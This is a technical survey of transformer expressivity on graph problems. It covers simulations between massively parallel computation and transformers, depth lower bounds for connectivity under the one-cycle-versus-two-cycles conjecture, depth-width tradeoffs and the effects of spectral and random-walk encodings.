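In 2024, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky showed that transformers can run algorithms written for clusters of computers. This approach is more general than designing a transformer for one problem.

The standard model of such clusters is *massively parallel computation* (MPC), which describes systems like MapReduce and Spark. The input has $N$ words of about $\log N$ bits each and is split among the machines. Each machine has a memory of $s = N^\delta$ words for some $\delta$ between 0 and 1, so no machine can hold the whole input. In each round, every machine computes some function of its memory and then exchanges messages with any other machines, sending at most $s$ words and receiving at most $s$ words. Algorithms are measured by the number of rounds they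 take.

Suppose the task is to add a million numbers and each machine can store 1,000 words. A thousand machines each add a thousand numbers and send their totals to one machine, which adds them. This takes one round of messages. If each machine could store only ten words, 100,000 machines would each add ten numbers, and combining their totals in groups of ten would take five rounds. For $N$ numbers and machines that store $s = N^\delta$ words, the number of rounds is roughly $\log N / \log s = 1/\delta$, which does not grow with $N$ as long as $\delta$ stays the same.

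Definitions differ on what a machine may compute between messages. *Simulations between Massively Parallel Computing and Distributed Computing* (Schneider and Werthmann, 2025) requires the computation to fit into the machine's memory. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky allow any function, both here and in the transformer's feed-forward network, so their models of the machine and the transformer limit only communication.

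### Turning rounds into layers

Each position in the transformer stands for one machine, and each layer for one round. The feed-forward network and the functions that produce queries, keys and values do the local computation, and attention delivers the messages.

Attention returns an average, but a machine has to receive its messages separately. If ten machines write to the same recipient, the recipient's position gets an average of ten vectors. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky solve this by placing several copies of each message at different places in a long vector. Some copies overlap with copies of other messages, but enough remain intact for the recipient to decode every message.

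The copies take up width. For an algorithm with $R$ rounds and memory $N^\delta$, which may not use random choices or more than about $N$ machines, the transformer has

$$L = R + 1, \qquad m = O(N^{4\delta} \log N), \qquad H = O(\log\log N)$$

The depth is almost perfect, but the width grows as the fourth power of the memory. A memory of ten words requires a width on the order of $10{,}000 \log N$. At $\delta = 1/4$, the width exceeds $N$, so a single position could hold the entire input and the theorem is no longer useful.

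Later in 2024, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues reduced the width to $O(N^{\delta'})$ for any $\delta' > \delta$, with a single head per layer. Their construction sends messages in stages through smaller and smaller groups of machines, the way a postal service sorts letters by region, then by town, then by street. Each machine exchanges messages with only a few others at each stage, so the construction needs fewer copies. If the algorithm has more machines than the prompt has tokens, blank tokens represent the extra machines.

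These stages require additional layers. The total is still proportional to $R$, but the proof multiplies it by a factor on the order of $1/\delta^2$ or $1/(\delta'-\delta)^2$, whichever is larger. For $\delta = 0.1$ and $\delta' = 0.2$, this is on the order of 100 layers per round. The theorem therefore shows how depth grows with the input, but not whether a 52-layer model can run a particular algorithm.

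### Turning layers into rounds

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky also proved that MPC algorithms can simulate transformers. If a transformer has $L$ layers and $mH = O(N^\delta)$, then for any $\delta'$ between $\delta$ and 1, an MPC algorithm can reproduce its output in $O(L/(\delta'-\delta))$ rounds, with $N^{\delta'}$ words of memory per machine. One machine per token computes the token's query, key and value. Another machine for each pair of tokens computes their score, and further machines pass the vectors around and add up the softmax sums. The algorithm uses about $N^2$ machines, or about 16 billion for a prompt of 128,000 tokens.

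The two models therefore match closely in time and memory but not in the number of machines. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast attention mechanisms*, point out that transformers might be strictly more powerful than MPC with about $N$ machines, and argue that the gap is probably inevitable for standard attention. One ordinary computer can simulate a round of $M$ machines in not much more than $M$ steps, if the memories are small and the local computations fast. An MPC algorithm for attention with far fewer than $N^2$ machines would therefore let one computer compute attention in far fewer than $N^2$ steps. Researchers in 2025 believed this was impossible, mainly because of results that assumed the strong exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so those results no longer support the argument, although attention may still need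 about $N^2$ steps.

Liu and colleagues closed most of the gap by changing the attention mechanism. In *approximate nearest neighbour attention*, a query gives weight only to keys that are close to it, and hashing finds these keys without comparing all pairs. The parameter $c$ sets how loosely "close" is defined. An MPC algorithm can simulate such a transformer in $O(L)$ rounds with at most about $N^{1+3/c^2}$ machines. For $c = 10$ and a million tokens, that is about 1.5 million machines, ignoring constant factors, instead of a trillion.

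| Simulation | Time | Memory or width | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC by a transformer (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky) | $R$ rounds → $R+1$ layers | $N^\delta$ → $N^{4\delta}\log N$ | at most about $N$ |
| MPC by a transformer (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues) | $R$ rounds → $O(R)$ layers | $N^\delta$ → $N^{\delta'}$ | one per token, including blanks |
| Transformer by MPC (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky) | $L$ layers → $O(L)$ rounds | $N^\delta$ → $N^{\delta'}$ | $N^2$ |
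| Nearest-neighbour transformer by MPC (Liu and colleagues) | $L$ layers → $O(L)$ rounds | $N^\delta$ → $N^{\delta'}$ | about $N^{1+3/c^2}$ |

Nearest-neighbour attention takes less compute than full attention but can still run MPC algorithms with only a constant factor more layers than rounds. In the proof, Liu and colleagues use only exact matches between queries and keys, because a machine's address can serve as the key for its messages. Shallow graph algorithms therefore need each position to be able to find any other by its address, which a fixed window does not allow, but they don't need every position to attend to every other. On the k-hop task, nearest-neighbour attention needs only $O(\log k)$ layers.

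### Connectivity in log D layers

These theorems turn every fast MPC algorithm into a shallow transformer. Coy and Czumaj (2021), in *Deterministic Massively Parallel Connectivity*, provided the algorithm for connectivity. From it, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky obtained transformers that find all the connected components of a graph with

$$L = O(\log D), \qquad m = O(N^\varepsilon), \qquad H = O(\log\log N)$$

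for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. Here $D$ is the largest diameter of any component, and the graph has $O(N)$ vertices and edges. The input is a plain edge list without blank tokens. Similar transformers find a *spanning forest*, a set of edges that keeps every component connected but contains no cycles.

With unlimited memory, $\log_2 D$ rounds would be enough. Every vertex would keep a list of all vertices within $r$ hops and fetch the lists of all the vertices on it, which doubles the radius each round. But the lists soon become too long to fit in the machines' memory, so algorithms of this type stop growing a list once it reaches some size $b$. They then choose a small set of leaders such that every full list contains at least one, and merge each vertex that has a full list into a leader on its list. About $n/b$ vertices remain, up to a logarithmic factor, so each has more memory and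 can keep a longer list in the next phase.

Earlier algorithms chose the leaders at random. Coy and Czumaj showed how to choose them without random numbers, which matters here because the simulation theorem covers only deterministic algorithms.

The difference between $\log D$ and $\log n$ can be large. In a social network of a million people who are all within 20 hops of each other, five doublings cover every distance, while a path through a million vertices needs 20 doublings. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula uses $\log n$, so it gives both graphs the same number of layers.

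### One cycle or two cycles

To show that logarithmic depth is also necessary, theorists use the problem of deciding whether a graph with $n$ vertices is one cycle through all of them or two separate cycles of $n/2$ vertices each. According to the *one cycle versus two cycles conjecture*, no MPC algorithm with polynomially many machines and $O(n^\delta)$ words per machine, for any $\delta < 1$, can do this in a number of rounds that grows more slowly than $\log n$. The problem is trivial if one machine can store the whole graph. Coy and Czumaj's version of the conjecture also covers randomized algorithms.

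In both cases, every vertex has two neighbours. In a graph with 1,000 vertices, exploring fewer than 250 hops in both directions from any vertex reveals only a path. At 250 hops, the two ends meet if the vertex is on a cycle of 500 vertices. If the explored distance can at most double in each round, reaching 250 hops takes at least eight rounds.

Schneider and Werthmann describe a model in which the distance a vertex can reach provably can't more than double each round. Each vertex is a machine that may contact only machines whose identifiers it has received, starting with its neighbours. Learning the identifier of a vertex $D$ hops away therefore takes about $\log_2 D$ rounds. MPC has no such restriction, and an algorithm need not explore the graph at all, so this argument doesn't prove the conjecture.

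If the edges had arrows pointing the same way around each cycle, there would be a faster way to tell one cycle from two. Suppose the vertices are numbered from 1 to $n$, and let $\pi(i)$ be the vertex that follows $i$. For even $n$, a standard fact about permutations implies that the number of pairs $i < j$ with $\pi(i) > \pi(j)$ is odd if there is one cycle and even if there are two. For example, the cycle 1→2→3→4→1 has three such pairs, while the cycles 1→2→1 and 3→4→3 have two in total. With one machine for each pair of vertices, counting them takes a constant number of rounds. This method doesn't work for edges without arrows, which are the ones the conjecture concerns. A fast way to add consistent arrows would refute the conjecture.

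### From the conjecture to transformers

Suppose a transformer with $L$ layers and $mH = O(N^\varepsilon)$, for some $\varepsilon < 1$, decides connectivity. It can then distinguish one cycle from two, because only the single cycle is connected. An MPC algorithm can simulate the transformer in $O(L)$ rounds with $N^2$ machines. The conjecture covers algorithms with any polynomial number of machines, so if it is true, $L = \Omega(\log N)$.

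Similar reasoning applies to smaller diameters, since a cycle of $2D$ vertices has diameter $D$. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved $L = \Omega(\log D)$ for graphs whose components have diameter up to $D$, when $D \geq N^\varepsilon$ and $mH = O(D^{1-\varepsilon})$. This lower bound matches the number of layers in their construction up to an unknown constant factor.

The conjecture also implies that a transformer with a causal mask and $mH = O(k^{1-\varepsilon})$ needs $\Omega(\log k)$ layers to solve the k-hop task when $k$ is even and grows as a power of $N$ with exponent at most $1/2$. Pointer doubling uses $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, so at these widths it can be improved by at most a constant factor.

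For some other architectures, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved much stronger limits on the k-hop task without assuming any conjecture. A recurrent network, which reads the input one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory in each layer, needs at least $k$ layers unless its width is at least on the order of $N/k^6$. A similar bound holds for low-rank attention, which reduces computation by replacing the table of attention weights with a product of two thin matrices. Because of the sixth power, these bounds matter only for very long inputs. For $k = 10$, the input must be well over a million tokens long.

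### The conjecture and the class L

A conjecture about one odd-looking problem might seem like a weak basis for a theory. If someone found a clever trick for cycles, perhaps nothing else would change. Nanongkai and Scquizzato (2020), in *Equivalence Classes and Conditional Hardness in Massively Parallel Computations*, showed that this is not so. The conjecture is equivalent to the statement that some problem in L takes at least on the order of $\log N$ rounds, which they write as

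$$\mathsf{L} \nsubseteq \mathsf{MPC}(o(\log N))$$

The equivalence relies on MPC's ability to evaluate circuits quickly. If every gate has two inputs, a gate depends on at most $2^d$ of the bits that lie $d$ levels below it. A machine with 1,000 words of memory can therefore compute ten levels at once, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ bits fit into its memory. A circuit of depth 20 takes about two rounds. In general, a machine with $N^\delta$ words of memory can compute about $\delta \log_2 N$ levels per round, so circuits of logarithmic depth take a constant number of rounds.

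The cycle problem is complete for L, and circuits of logarithmic depth can translate every other problem in L into it. A faster algorithm for cycles would thus give faster algorithms for all of L, including testing whether a graph can be drawn without crossing edges, finding minimum cuts and evaluating logical formulas. That no one has found a faster method for any of these problems supports the conjecture. (The equivalence requires enough machines, though still only a polynomial number.)

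The cycle conjecture is a stronger assumption than TC0 ≠ L. If connectivity were in NC1, a constant number of rounds would be enough to solve it, which would contradict the conjecture. So the conjecture implies that NC1 differs from L, and therefore that TC0 does too. It also gives a stronger bound on depth. It rules out any number of layers that grows more slowly than $\log n$, whereas TC0 ≠ L rules out a fixed number but would still allow, say, $\log\log n$. However, the circuit argument covers every polynomial width, while the cycle argument works only when $mH$ grows more slowly than the length of the input.

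### Why an unconditional proof is hard

Tim Roughgarden, Sergei Vassilvitskii and Joshua Wang proved, without relying on a conjecture, that connectivity takes $\Omega(\log_s n)$ MPC rounds. But for a million vertices and 1,000 words of memory per machine, $\log_s n$ is only 2. When $s = n^\delta$ for a fixed $\delta$, it equals $1/\delta$ regardless of the graph's size.

They also showed why a better bound would be difficult to prove. Given enough machines, every problem in NC1 takes a constant number of rounds. Proving that some problem in P takes more than a constant number would therefore prove that NC1 and P are different classes. Whether they differ is an old question, which Nanongkai and Scquizzato describe as "a whisker away" from P versus NP.

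The same barrier applies to transformers, because Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues showed that transformers with width $N^\varepsilon$ and polynomially many blank tokens can simulate any constant-round MPC algorithm in a constant number of layers. A proof that such transformers need a growing number of layers for connectivity would therefore separate NC1 from L. It would have to show more than a separation of TC0 from L, because the feed-forward networks in this model can compute any function.

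### Parallelizable tasks and search tasks

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues used Nanongkai and Scquizzato's classes to sort graph problems by how hard they are for transformers. They distinguish two groups of problems that are harder than retrieval tasks such as counting edges.

*Parallelizable tasks* are complete for L, and MPC algorithms can convert any of them into connectivity in a constant number of rounds. These tasks include connectivity itself, checking for cycles, finding a minimum spanning forest, and testing whether a graph is *bipartite*, meaning that its vertices can be split into two groups with no edges inside either group. *Search tasks*, such as finding the diameter and deciding directed reachability, are complete for NL, and MPC algorithms can convert any of them into the shortest-path problem, also in a constant number of rounds.

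Finding the length of a shortest path is as hard as directed reachability, even in undirected graphs, because lengths can encode directions. Given a directed graph with $n$ vertices, we can build an undirected graph from $n$ copies of its vertex set, numbered 0 to $n-1$. For each arrow $u \to v$, an edge joins $u$ in each copy to $v in the next copy. Each vertex is also joined to itself in the next copy. A path from $s$ in copy 0 to $t$ in copy $n-1$ has $n-1$ hops only if every hop goes one copy forward, which is possible exactly when the arrows lead from $s$ to $t$.

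In the five-vertex example, the distance from A in layer 0 to D in layer 4 is four hops. The distance to E in layer 4 is six, because the path has to follow the arrow E→D backwards, which takes it back one layer. Both copies are connected to A, so we can tell them apart by distance but not by connectivity.

The table lists transformer sizes that are enough to solve these tasks. Under the assumption in the last column, the tasks also require logarithmic depth, as long as $mH$ is at most $N^{\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon < 1$ and the number of extra tokens is polynomial.

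| Tasks | Sufficient depth | Sufficient width | Extra tokens | Logarithmic depth is needed if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, minimum spanning forest | $O(\log N)$ | $N^\varepsilon$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$ | none | the cycle conjecture holds |
| Cycle check and other parallelizable tasks | $O(\log N)$ | $N^\varepsilon$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$ | fewer than about $N^4$ | the cycle conjecture holds |
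| The same tasks, with a wider model | $O(\log N)$ | $N^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ | none | the cycle conjecture holds |
| Shortest path, diameter and other search tasks | $O(\log N)$ | $N^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ | none | some problem in NL takes about $\log N$ rounds |

Because NL contains L, the assumption for search tasks is weaker than the cycle conjecture. Nanongkai and Scquizzato proved the corresponding bound for MPC rounds, and it carries over to transformer layers because MPC can simulate transformers.

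The width requirement of $N^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ also comes from circuits. Every problem in L or NL has polynomial-size circuits whose depth is on the order of $(\log N)^2$. An MPC round can evaluate on the order of $\log N$ levels, so $O(\log N)$ rounds are enough for these circuits, but the known general method requires more than $\sqrt{N}$ words of memory per machine. For a prompt of 128,000 tokens, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 358, far below Muse Glimmer's width of 6,656. The width requirement may therefore not be a serious obstacle in practice, though the theorem's unknown constants could change that.

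In 2024, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues did not know whether extra tokens could replace the extra width for search tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction shows that they can for directed reachability, using constant width and polynomially many blank tokens. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues had already shown that a small-width solution to one search task gives solutions to all the others with similar depth and about $N^3$ more blank tokens. Extra tokens should therefore also be able to replace extra width for shortest paths and diameter.

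Most of these constructions have no causal mask, but language models can make up for the mask with more blank tokens. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues point out that a decoder can simulate an unmasked $L$-layer model if it has room for about $L$ further copies of the input. Each copy comes after the last, so its tokens can attend to the complete results of the previous layer.

Some problems about a whole graph need less than logarithmic depth. With width $N^\varepsilon$ and enough blank tokens, a transformer can count the triangles in a graph in $O(\log\log N)$ layers, because a triangle involves only three vertices and the model never has to follow a long path. Logarithmic depth is probably too little for evaluating a Boolean circuit, which is a directed graph of gates. This problem is among the hardest in P, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that even a transformer whose depth is any fixed power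 of $\log n$ can't solve it unless every problem in P has polynomial-size circuits of such depth.

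## Which graph problems can a fixed number of layers solve if the model is wide enough?

The cycle conjecture implies that connectivity needs logarithmic depth, but only for models whose width grows more slowly than the input length. Many other graph questions don't involve long paths, and a fixed number of layers can answer them with little width. With enough width, two attention layers can solve connectivity, but only if the feed-forward network does most of the computation.

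### Questions that take one layer

A transformer with one layer, a single head and a width that grows like $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens, can count vertices, count edges, check whether an edge exists and find the degree of a vertex. Sanford and colleagues call these *retrieval tasks*. The input is the compact list with one token per vertex, edge and question.

For the degree of a vertex, each vertex number $v$ first gets a code made of $r$ pairs of sines and cosines:

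$$\eta(v) = \big(\sin 2\pi a_1 v,\ \cos 2\pi a_1 v,\ \ldots,\ \sin 2\pi a_r v,\ \cos 2\pi a_r v\big)$$

The dot product of a vertex's code with itself is $r$. The dot product of two different vertices' codes is a sum of $r$ cosines that mostly cancel. If $r$ is a large enough multiple of $\log N$, some choice of the frequencies $a_1, \ldots, a_r$ keeps this sum below $r/4$ for every pair. The token for an edge between $u$ and $v$ carries $\eta(u) + \eta(v)$, rescaled so that its dot product with either vertex's code is exactly $r$.

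The question token uses $\eta(v)$ as its query. It gets a score of $r$ from itself, from the token for $v$, and from every edge at $v$. All other tokens score at most $r/4$, and softmax gives them almost no weight, even in total. The attention therefore divides almost equally among $\deg(v) + 2$ tokens. The question token has value 1 and all others have value 0, so the output is about

$$\frac{1}{\deg(v) + 2}$$

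The feed-forward network inverts this number, subtracts 2 and rounds down. For vertex D in the five-vertex graph, five tokens share the attention: the question, D itself and three edges. The attention output is about 0.2, and $1/0.2 - 2 = 3$.

The other retrieval tasks use the same idea. To count vertices, the question token attends equally to itself and all vertex tokens, and receives $1/(|V|+1)$. To check whether two vertices share an edge, the question token uses the code for that pair as its query. An edge joining the pair scores about $2r$, while an edge that contains only one of the two vertices scores about $r$.

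Small models learn some of these tasks quickly. After training on 1,000 examples, a transformer with 60 million parameters counted vertices and edges without error. It correctly identified whether an edge existed only 68 percent of the time, but this rose to 96 percent after 100,000 examples.

Sanford and colleagues proved that a single layer with logarithmic precision needs $mH$ of at least about $N/\log N$ to solve connectivity, shortest paths or cycle checking. This holds even when the paths are short. In one family of hard graphs, the start and the target are each linked to their own outer vertices, with a row of middle vertices between the two sides. Any path from start to target takes four hops, and one exists only if some middle vertex has links to both sides. Finding such a vertex is the same problem as finding a day when Alice and Bob are both free. Two layers can solve these graphs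 at small width, because each middle vertex can compute its degree in the first layer and the question token can check in the second whether any of them has degree 2.

### Patterns of constant size

Fixed depth is also enough to find any pattern with a fixed number $k$ of vertices, such as a triangle or a short path. The simplest method uses blank tokens. Each token stands for a choice of $k$ vertices, looks up the edges between them and checks whether they form the pattern. A later layer then averages the results. This takes little width but about $n^k$ blank tokens, which is a million for triangles in a graph with 100 vertices. Finding a path of $k$ hops between two given vertices takes only about $n^{k-1}$ blank tokens, because only the $k-1$ vertices between the ends have to be chosen.

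*Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) proves that a constant number of layers can count the copies of any $k$-vertex pattern in a graph with $n$ vertices if the width is $O(n^{2-1/k})$. Each token is a row of the graph's adjacency matrix, and no blank tokens are needed.

The method divides the vertices into $n^{1/k}$ groups. To count triangles ($k = 3$) in a graph with 1,000 vertices, it uses 10 groups of 100. A triangle's corners lie in at most three groups, and there are 120 ways to choose three groups, so 120 of the 1,000 positions can each collect the adjacency matrix rows for one choice of three groups and count triangles there. Each of these positions holds 300,000 of the matrix's million entries. The proof as written keeps only the edges inside each group, which would miss a triangle spread over three groups. Keeping the complete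 rows fixes this and still fits the stated width.

The width approaches $n^2$ as $k$ grows, and the feed-forward networks grow exponentially with $k$, so the method is practical only for small patterns.

### Linear width

A transformer that receives adjacency rows and has width proportional to $n$ can count walks of any fixed length. Yehudai and colleagues choose the queries and keys so that the score between vertices $i$ and $j$ is a large number if they share an edge and 0 otherwise. Vertex $i$ then attends equally to its neighbours and receives the average of their rows. The feed-forward network multiplies this average by the degree of $i$, which gives row $i$ of $A^2$. In the undirected five-vertex graph, vertex A's only neighbour is B, whose row is (1, 0, 1, 1, 0). Vertex A has the same row in $A^2$, because there is one two-step walk from A to each of A, C and D.

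Each further layer multiplies by $A$, so $O(k)$ layers give $A^k$. The range grows by only one hop per layer, whereas in the disentangled transformer it triples with each layer. However, this construction uses ordinary softmax attention and gives exact counts.

The diagonal entries of $A^k$ count the walks that return to their starting vertex after $k$ steps. For $k = 3$ in an undirected graph, each triangle contributes six such walks. From $k = 4$ onward, some of these walks go back along an edge they have already used, so the model has to subtract them to count cycles. For $k = 4$, it can compute the number to subtract using the vertex degrees.

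In a directed graph, $A^2$ reveals *2-cycles*, which are pairs of vertices with arrows in both directions. Yehudai and colleagues proved that linear width is also necessary for this task, up to logarithmic factors, if the tokens are adjacency rows. Any transformer that detects 2-cycles must satisfy

$$mpHL = \Omega(n)$$

The proof uses the communication method and doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. Alice holds the arrows from one half of the vertices to the other, and Bob holds those going the other way. Each of them can hold on the order of $n^2$ arrows, but a layer carries only about $nmpH$ bits between them. Logarithmic depth therefore can't make up for a width such as $\sqrt{n}$.

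In many models even a very large depth wouldn't help. If a model converts each row to $m$ numbers of $p$ bits before the first layer, Alice can send Bob all her converted rows in about $nmp$ bits, and he can run every layer himself. So $mp$ must grow in proportion to $n$ however many layers the model has, because otherwise the conversion discards too much of each row for later layers to restore.

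The difficulty comes from the encoding. If each arrow has its own token, the token for $u \to v$ can look up $v \to u$ in a single layer of logarithmic width, as in the edge check above. However, this makes the input much longer, since a dense graph has on the order of $n^2$ arrows.

Adjacency rows also become cheaper when every vertex has few neighbours. For graphs of degree at most $d$, Yehudai and colleagues detect 2-cycles in one layer of width $O(d \log n)$. Each vertex $j$ gets a vector $y_j$, and each row $x_i$ gets a compressed code $\varphi(x_i)$. The product $\varphi(x_i) \cdot y_j$ is 1 if there is an arrow from $i$ to $j$ and at most ½ otherwise. The attention score is

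$$s_{ij} = c\,\big(\varphi(x_i) \cdot y_j + \varphi(x_j) \cdot y_i\big)$$

for a large constant $c$. It equals $2c$ if both arrows exist and is at most $1.5c$ if either is missing. A dummy token always scores $1.75c$, so it gets nearly all the attention unless vertex $i$ has a partner. For a million vertices of degree at most 10, $d \log_2 n$ is about 200, compared with a million for the general method.

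### Collecting the whole graph at one position

Telling one cycle from two, the standard hard problem for moderate width, takes only two layers at linear width. Every vertex in such a graph has two neighbours, $i$ and $j$. The feed-forward network in the first layer computes $i + j$ and $i^2 + j^2$ from the vertex's row of the adjacency matrix, and these sums determine $i$ and $j$. For example, sums of 10 and 58 mean that the neighbours are 3 and 7. The network then writes the vertex's number and its neighbours' numbers into three places reserved for that vertex in a vector of length $3n$. In the second layer, each position attends equally to all others and adds up their vectors, which gives it the complete list of edges. The last feed-forward network then determines whether the edges form one cycle.

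General graphs have up to about $n^2/2$ edges, too many for a vector of length linear in $n$. Yehudai and colleagues therefore outline a solution that uses *linear sketching*, a compression method that Kook Jin Ahn, Sudipto Guha and Andrew McGregor applied to connectivity in 2012. Each vertex has a list of its edges, in which an edge counts as $+1$ at its lower-numbered end and $-1$ at the other. If we add the lists for a set of vertices, the edges inside the set cancel and only the edges that leave it remain.

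A random matrix compresses each list into a sketch whose length grows only like a power of $\log n$, and one can still recover one of the remaining edges from it. Because the compression is linear, the sketch of a set of vertices is the sum of their individual sketches. The transformer collects all the sketches at one position, where the feed-forward network starts with each vertex in its own group. The network finds an edge leaving each group, merges the groups that these edges join, and repeats both steps for about $\log n$ rounds.

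The sketches take $O(n \log^3 n)$ memory in total. For 1,000 vertices, $\log_2^3 n$ is also about 1,000, so without knowing the constant we can't expect any saving over storing the whole adjacency matrix. For a million vertices it is about 8,000, and the saving could be large. The method also works only with high probability. A trained model has fixed weights, so a sketching matrix that works for most graphs may still fail on some.

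If the width is on the order of $n^2$ for a graph with $n$ vertices, one position can hold the whole adjacency matrix, and two layers can solve any graph problem. At one bit per entry, one position of Muse Glimmer can hold the matrix of a graph with 326 vertices.

Some problems seem to need almost that much width. In *Eulerian cycle verification*, the model receives a graph that may have several edges between the same two vertices, and a list of path fragments, each made of two consecutive edges. It has to decide whether the fragments form a single cycle that uses every edge once. Yehudai and colleagues proved that if the cycle conjecture is true, width $O(n^{2-\varepsilon})$ is not enough for any $\varepsilon > 0$ unless depth grows at least logarithmically. The proof starts with a cycle problem on about $n^2/2$ vertices and merges them into $n$ vertices, keeping all the edges. A solution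 for $n = 1{,}000$ would therefore distinguish one cycle from two on about half a million vertices.

### Where the sequential work goes

The two-layer solution for connectivity seems to contradict the circuit argument that no fixed number of layers is enough at any polynomial width if TC0 differs from L. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues state this limit even for complete adjacency rows, and four of them also worked on the paper with the two-layer solution.

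The two results make different assumptions about local computation. The circuit argument covers only feed-forward networks that small circuits of constant depth can compute. This includes the networks in real models, which usually consist of two or three matrix multiplications. Yehudai and colleagues instead let the network compute any function of the vector at its position. They note that polynomial size is enough, because a network of that size can simulate an efficient algorithm for connectivity. But it has to carry out the algorithm's steps one after another, so it needs many internal layers. If TC0 differs from L, the number of internal layers must grow with the graph unless the network has more than polynomially many neurons. The construction has a fixed depth only if we count attention layers alone.

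Sanford and colleagues require the width to grow more slowly than the length of the input, so that no position can collect the whole graph. Width linear in the number of nodes $n$ breaks this requirement on the cycle problem, where the graph has only $n$ edges, but meets it on dense graphs, where the input has $n^2$ entries.

Nikolentzos, Kelesis and Vazirgiannis (2026) proved in *On the theoretical expressive power of graph transformers for solving graph problems* that, under certain conditions, a two-layer graph transformer is Turing universal, meaning it can compute anything a computer can. Their proof uses a link between graph transformers and the Congested Clique, a model of distributed computing that counts rounds of messages but not local computation.

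Most of the other constructions don't need unrestricted networks. Finding degrees, multiplying adjacency matrices, detecting 2-cycles and counting small patterns take only simple local steps, so they are compatible with the circuit bound. Allowing any local computation strengthens the lower bound for 2-cycles, because the bound then also applies to every weaker network.

This also explains two conclusions that sound contradictory. Merrill and Sabharwal write that increasing depth is more efficient than increasing width, while Yehudai and colleagues write that a moderate increase in width allows much shallower models. For connectivity with ordinary feed-forward networks, the circuit argument supports Merrill and Sabharwal's conclusion. For 2-cycles in dense graphs, a few more layers can't make up for a narrow model's lack of width.

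### Trading depth for width in trained models

Yehudai and colleagues trained five models with about 100,000 parameters each, ranging from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40. The tasks were connectivity, triangle counting and 4-cycle counting on graphs with 50 or 100 vertices. All five models reached similar accuracy, but the shallow ones trained and ran much faster, because graphics cards can process the numbers within a layer in parallel and have to process the layers in order.

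This supports using wide models on small graphs, but it is weak evidence about connectivity in general. Random graphs of this size often have short paths, and the ten-layer model might have had an advantage if the task had required long ones. In two of the four types of graph in the connectivity data, the disconnected graphs also had fewer edges, so a model could get many answers right by counting edges.

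In another experiment, one-layer models were trained to count 4-cycles in graphs with 50 to 400 vertices. The width at which they began to fail grew roughly in proportion to the number of vertices. The general theorem for four-vertex patterns gives a width of $n^{1.75}$, but 4-cycles can also be counted from powers of the adjacency matrix $A$, which takes only linear width.

Linear width is realistic for some applications. Common molecular datasets have fewer than 40 atoms per graph on average, and many models for them are wider than that. But language models usually read graphs as edge lists rather than adjacency rows.

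### What the encoding makes cheap

Encodings can also include information computed from the graph beforehand. *Spectral features* come from the Laplacian matrix, which has the vertices' degrees on its diagonal and $-1$ for each edge. Each vertex's token holds that vertex's entries in the matrix's eigenvectors, together with the eigenvalues. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of connected components, so the model can decide connectivity by checking whether the second-smallest eigenvalue is zero. This requires no attention, because the preprocessing has already computed the eigenvalues.

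Finding a single edge is possible but awkward with these features. If $u_k(i)$ is the coordinate of vertex $i$ in the $k$-th eigenvector and $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue, then for two different vertices

$$\sum_{k} \lambda_k\, u_k(i)\, u_k(j) = -A_{ij}$$

This sum is very sensitive to small changes in the coordinates, especially when vertices have high degree. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues conclude that a one-layer model needs either very large attention scores or very large weights elsewhere, in proportion to the maximum degree. Their proof assumes that the model reproduces the formula's slope as well as its values on actual graphs, so the result is better read as a sign that training may be difficult than as a strict limit. In their experiments with spectral features, the bound on the attention scores rose to about $10^9$ and the training gradients shrank by four to five orders of magnitude,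 but neither happened with adjacency rows.

A model that receives only part of a graph's spectrum cannot solve some tasks. Suppose two hubs each have edges to the same 98 vertices, and there are no other edges. Adding an edge between the hubs creates 98 triangles but changes only one eigenvalue, from 98 to 100. A model that receives only the 98 smallest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors gets the same input for both graphs, so it cannot tell which one has triangles.

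Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also study *random-walk features*, the probabilities that a random walk starting at a vertex is at that vertex again after 1, 2, 3 or more steps. The probability for $k$ steps is positive exactly when there is a closed walk of $k$ steps from that vertex. If the model receives adjacency rows instead, no fixed number of layers can detect such walks for all $k$ if TC0 differs from NC1, because one can encode a product of $k$ permutations of five items as a graph. But the return probability can be as small as $n^{-k}$, which takes about $k \log n$ bits to store, so random-walk features need high precision for long walks.

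Random-walk features lose information about the graph no matter how long the walks are. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found two graphs with 12 vertices, only one of which can be drawn without crossing edges, that have identical features. A model that relies on these features therefore cannot tell the graphs apart, whatever its depth or width.

The paper states lower bounds of $\Omega(\log k)$ layers for closed walks and $\Omega(\log n)$ for connectivity with adjacency rows, but its proofs only rule out a fixed number of layers. They would still allow a depth that grows more slowly than the stated bounds, such as $\log\log n$.

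Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested connectivity on pairs of dense random graphs joined by either three edges or none. One layer with spectral features solved the task perfectly for up to 256 vertices, while accuracy with adjacency rows fell to nearly chance from 128 vertices on. This fits the predicted difference between encodings, but probably doesn't demonstrate a depth limit. Two dense graphs joined by three edges have a small diameter, so five or seven layers should be enough to cross it. The models more likely failed because of their width or training.

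On practical tasks, no single encoding was best:

| Task and measure | Adjacency rows | Spectral | Random walk | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the largest clique (F1, higher is better) | 25.2 | 9.8 | 10.8 | 26.7 |
| Putting vertices in order (error, lower is better) | 0.196 | 0.246 | 0.252 | 0.192 |
| Toxicity of molecules (ROC-AUC, higher is better) | 76.7 | 81.4 | 76.3 | 76.9 |
| ZINC, a molecular property (error, lower is better) | 0.562 | 0.678 | 0.342 | 0.392 |

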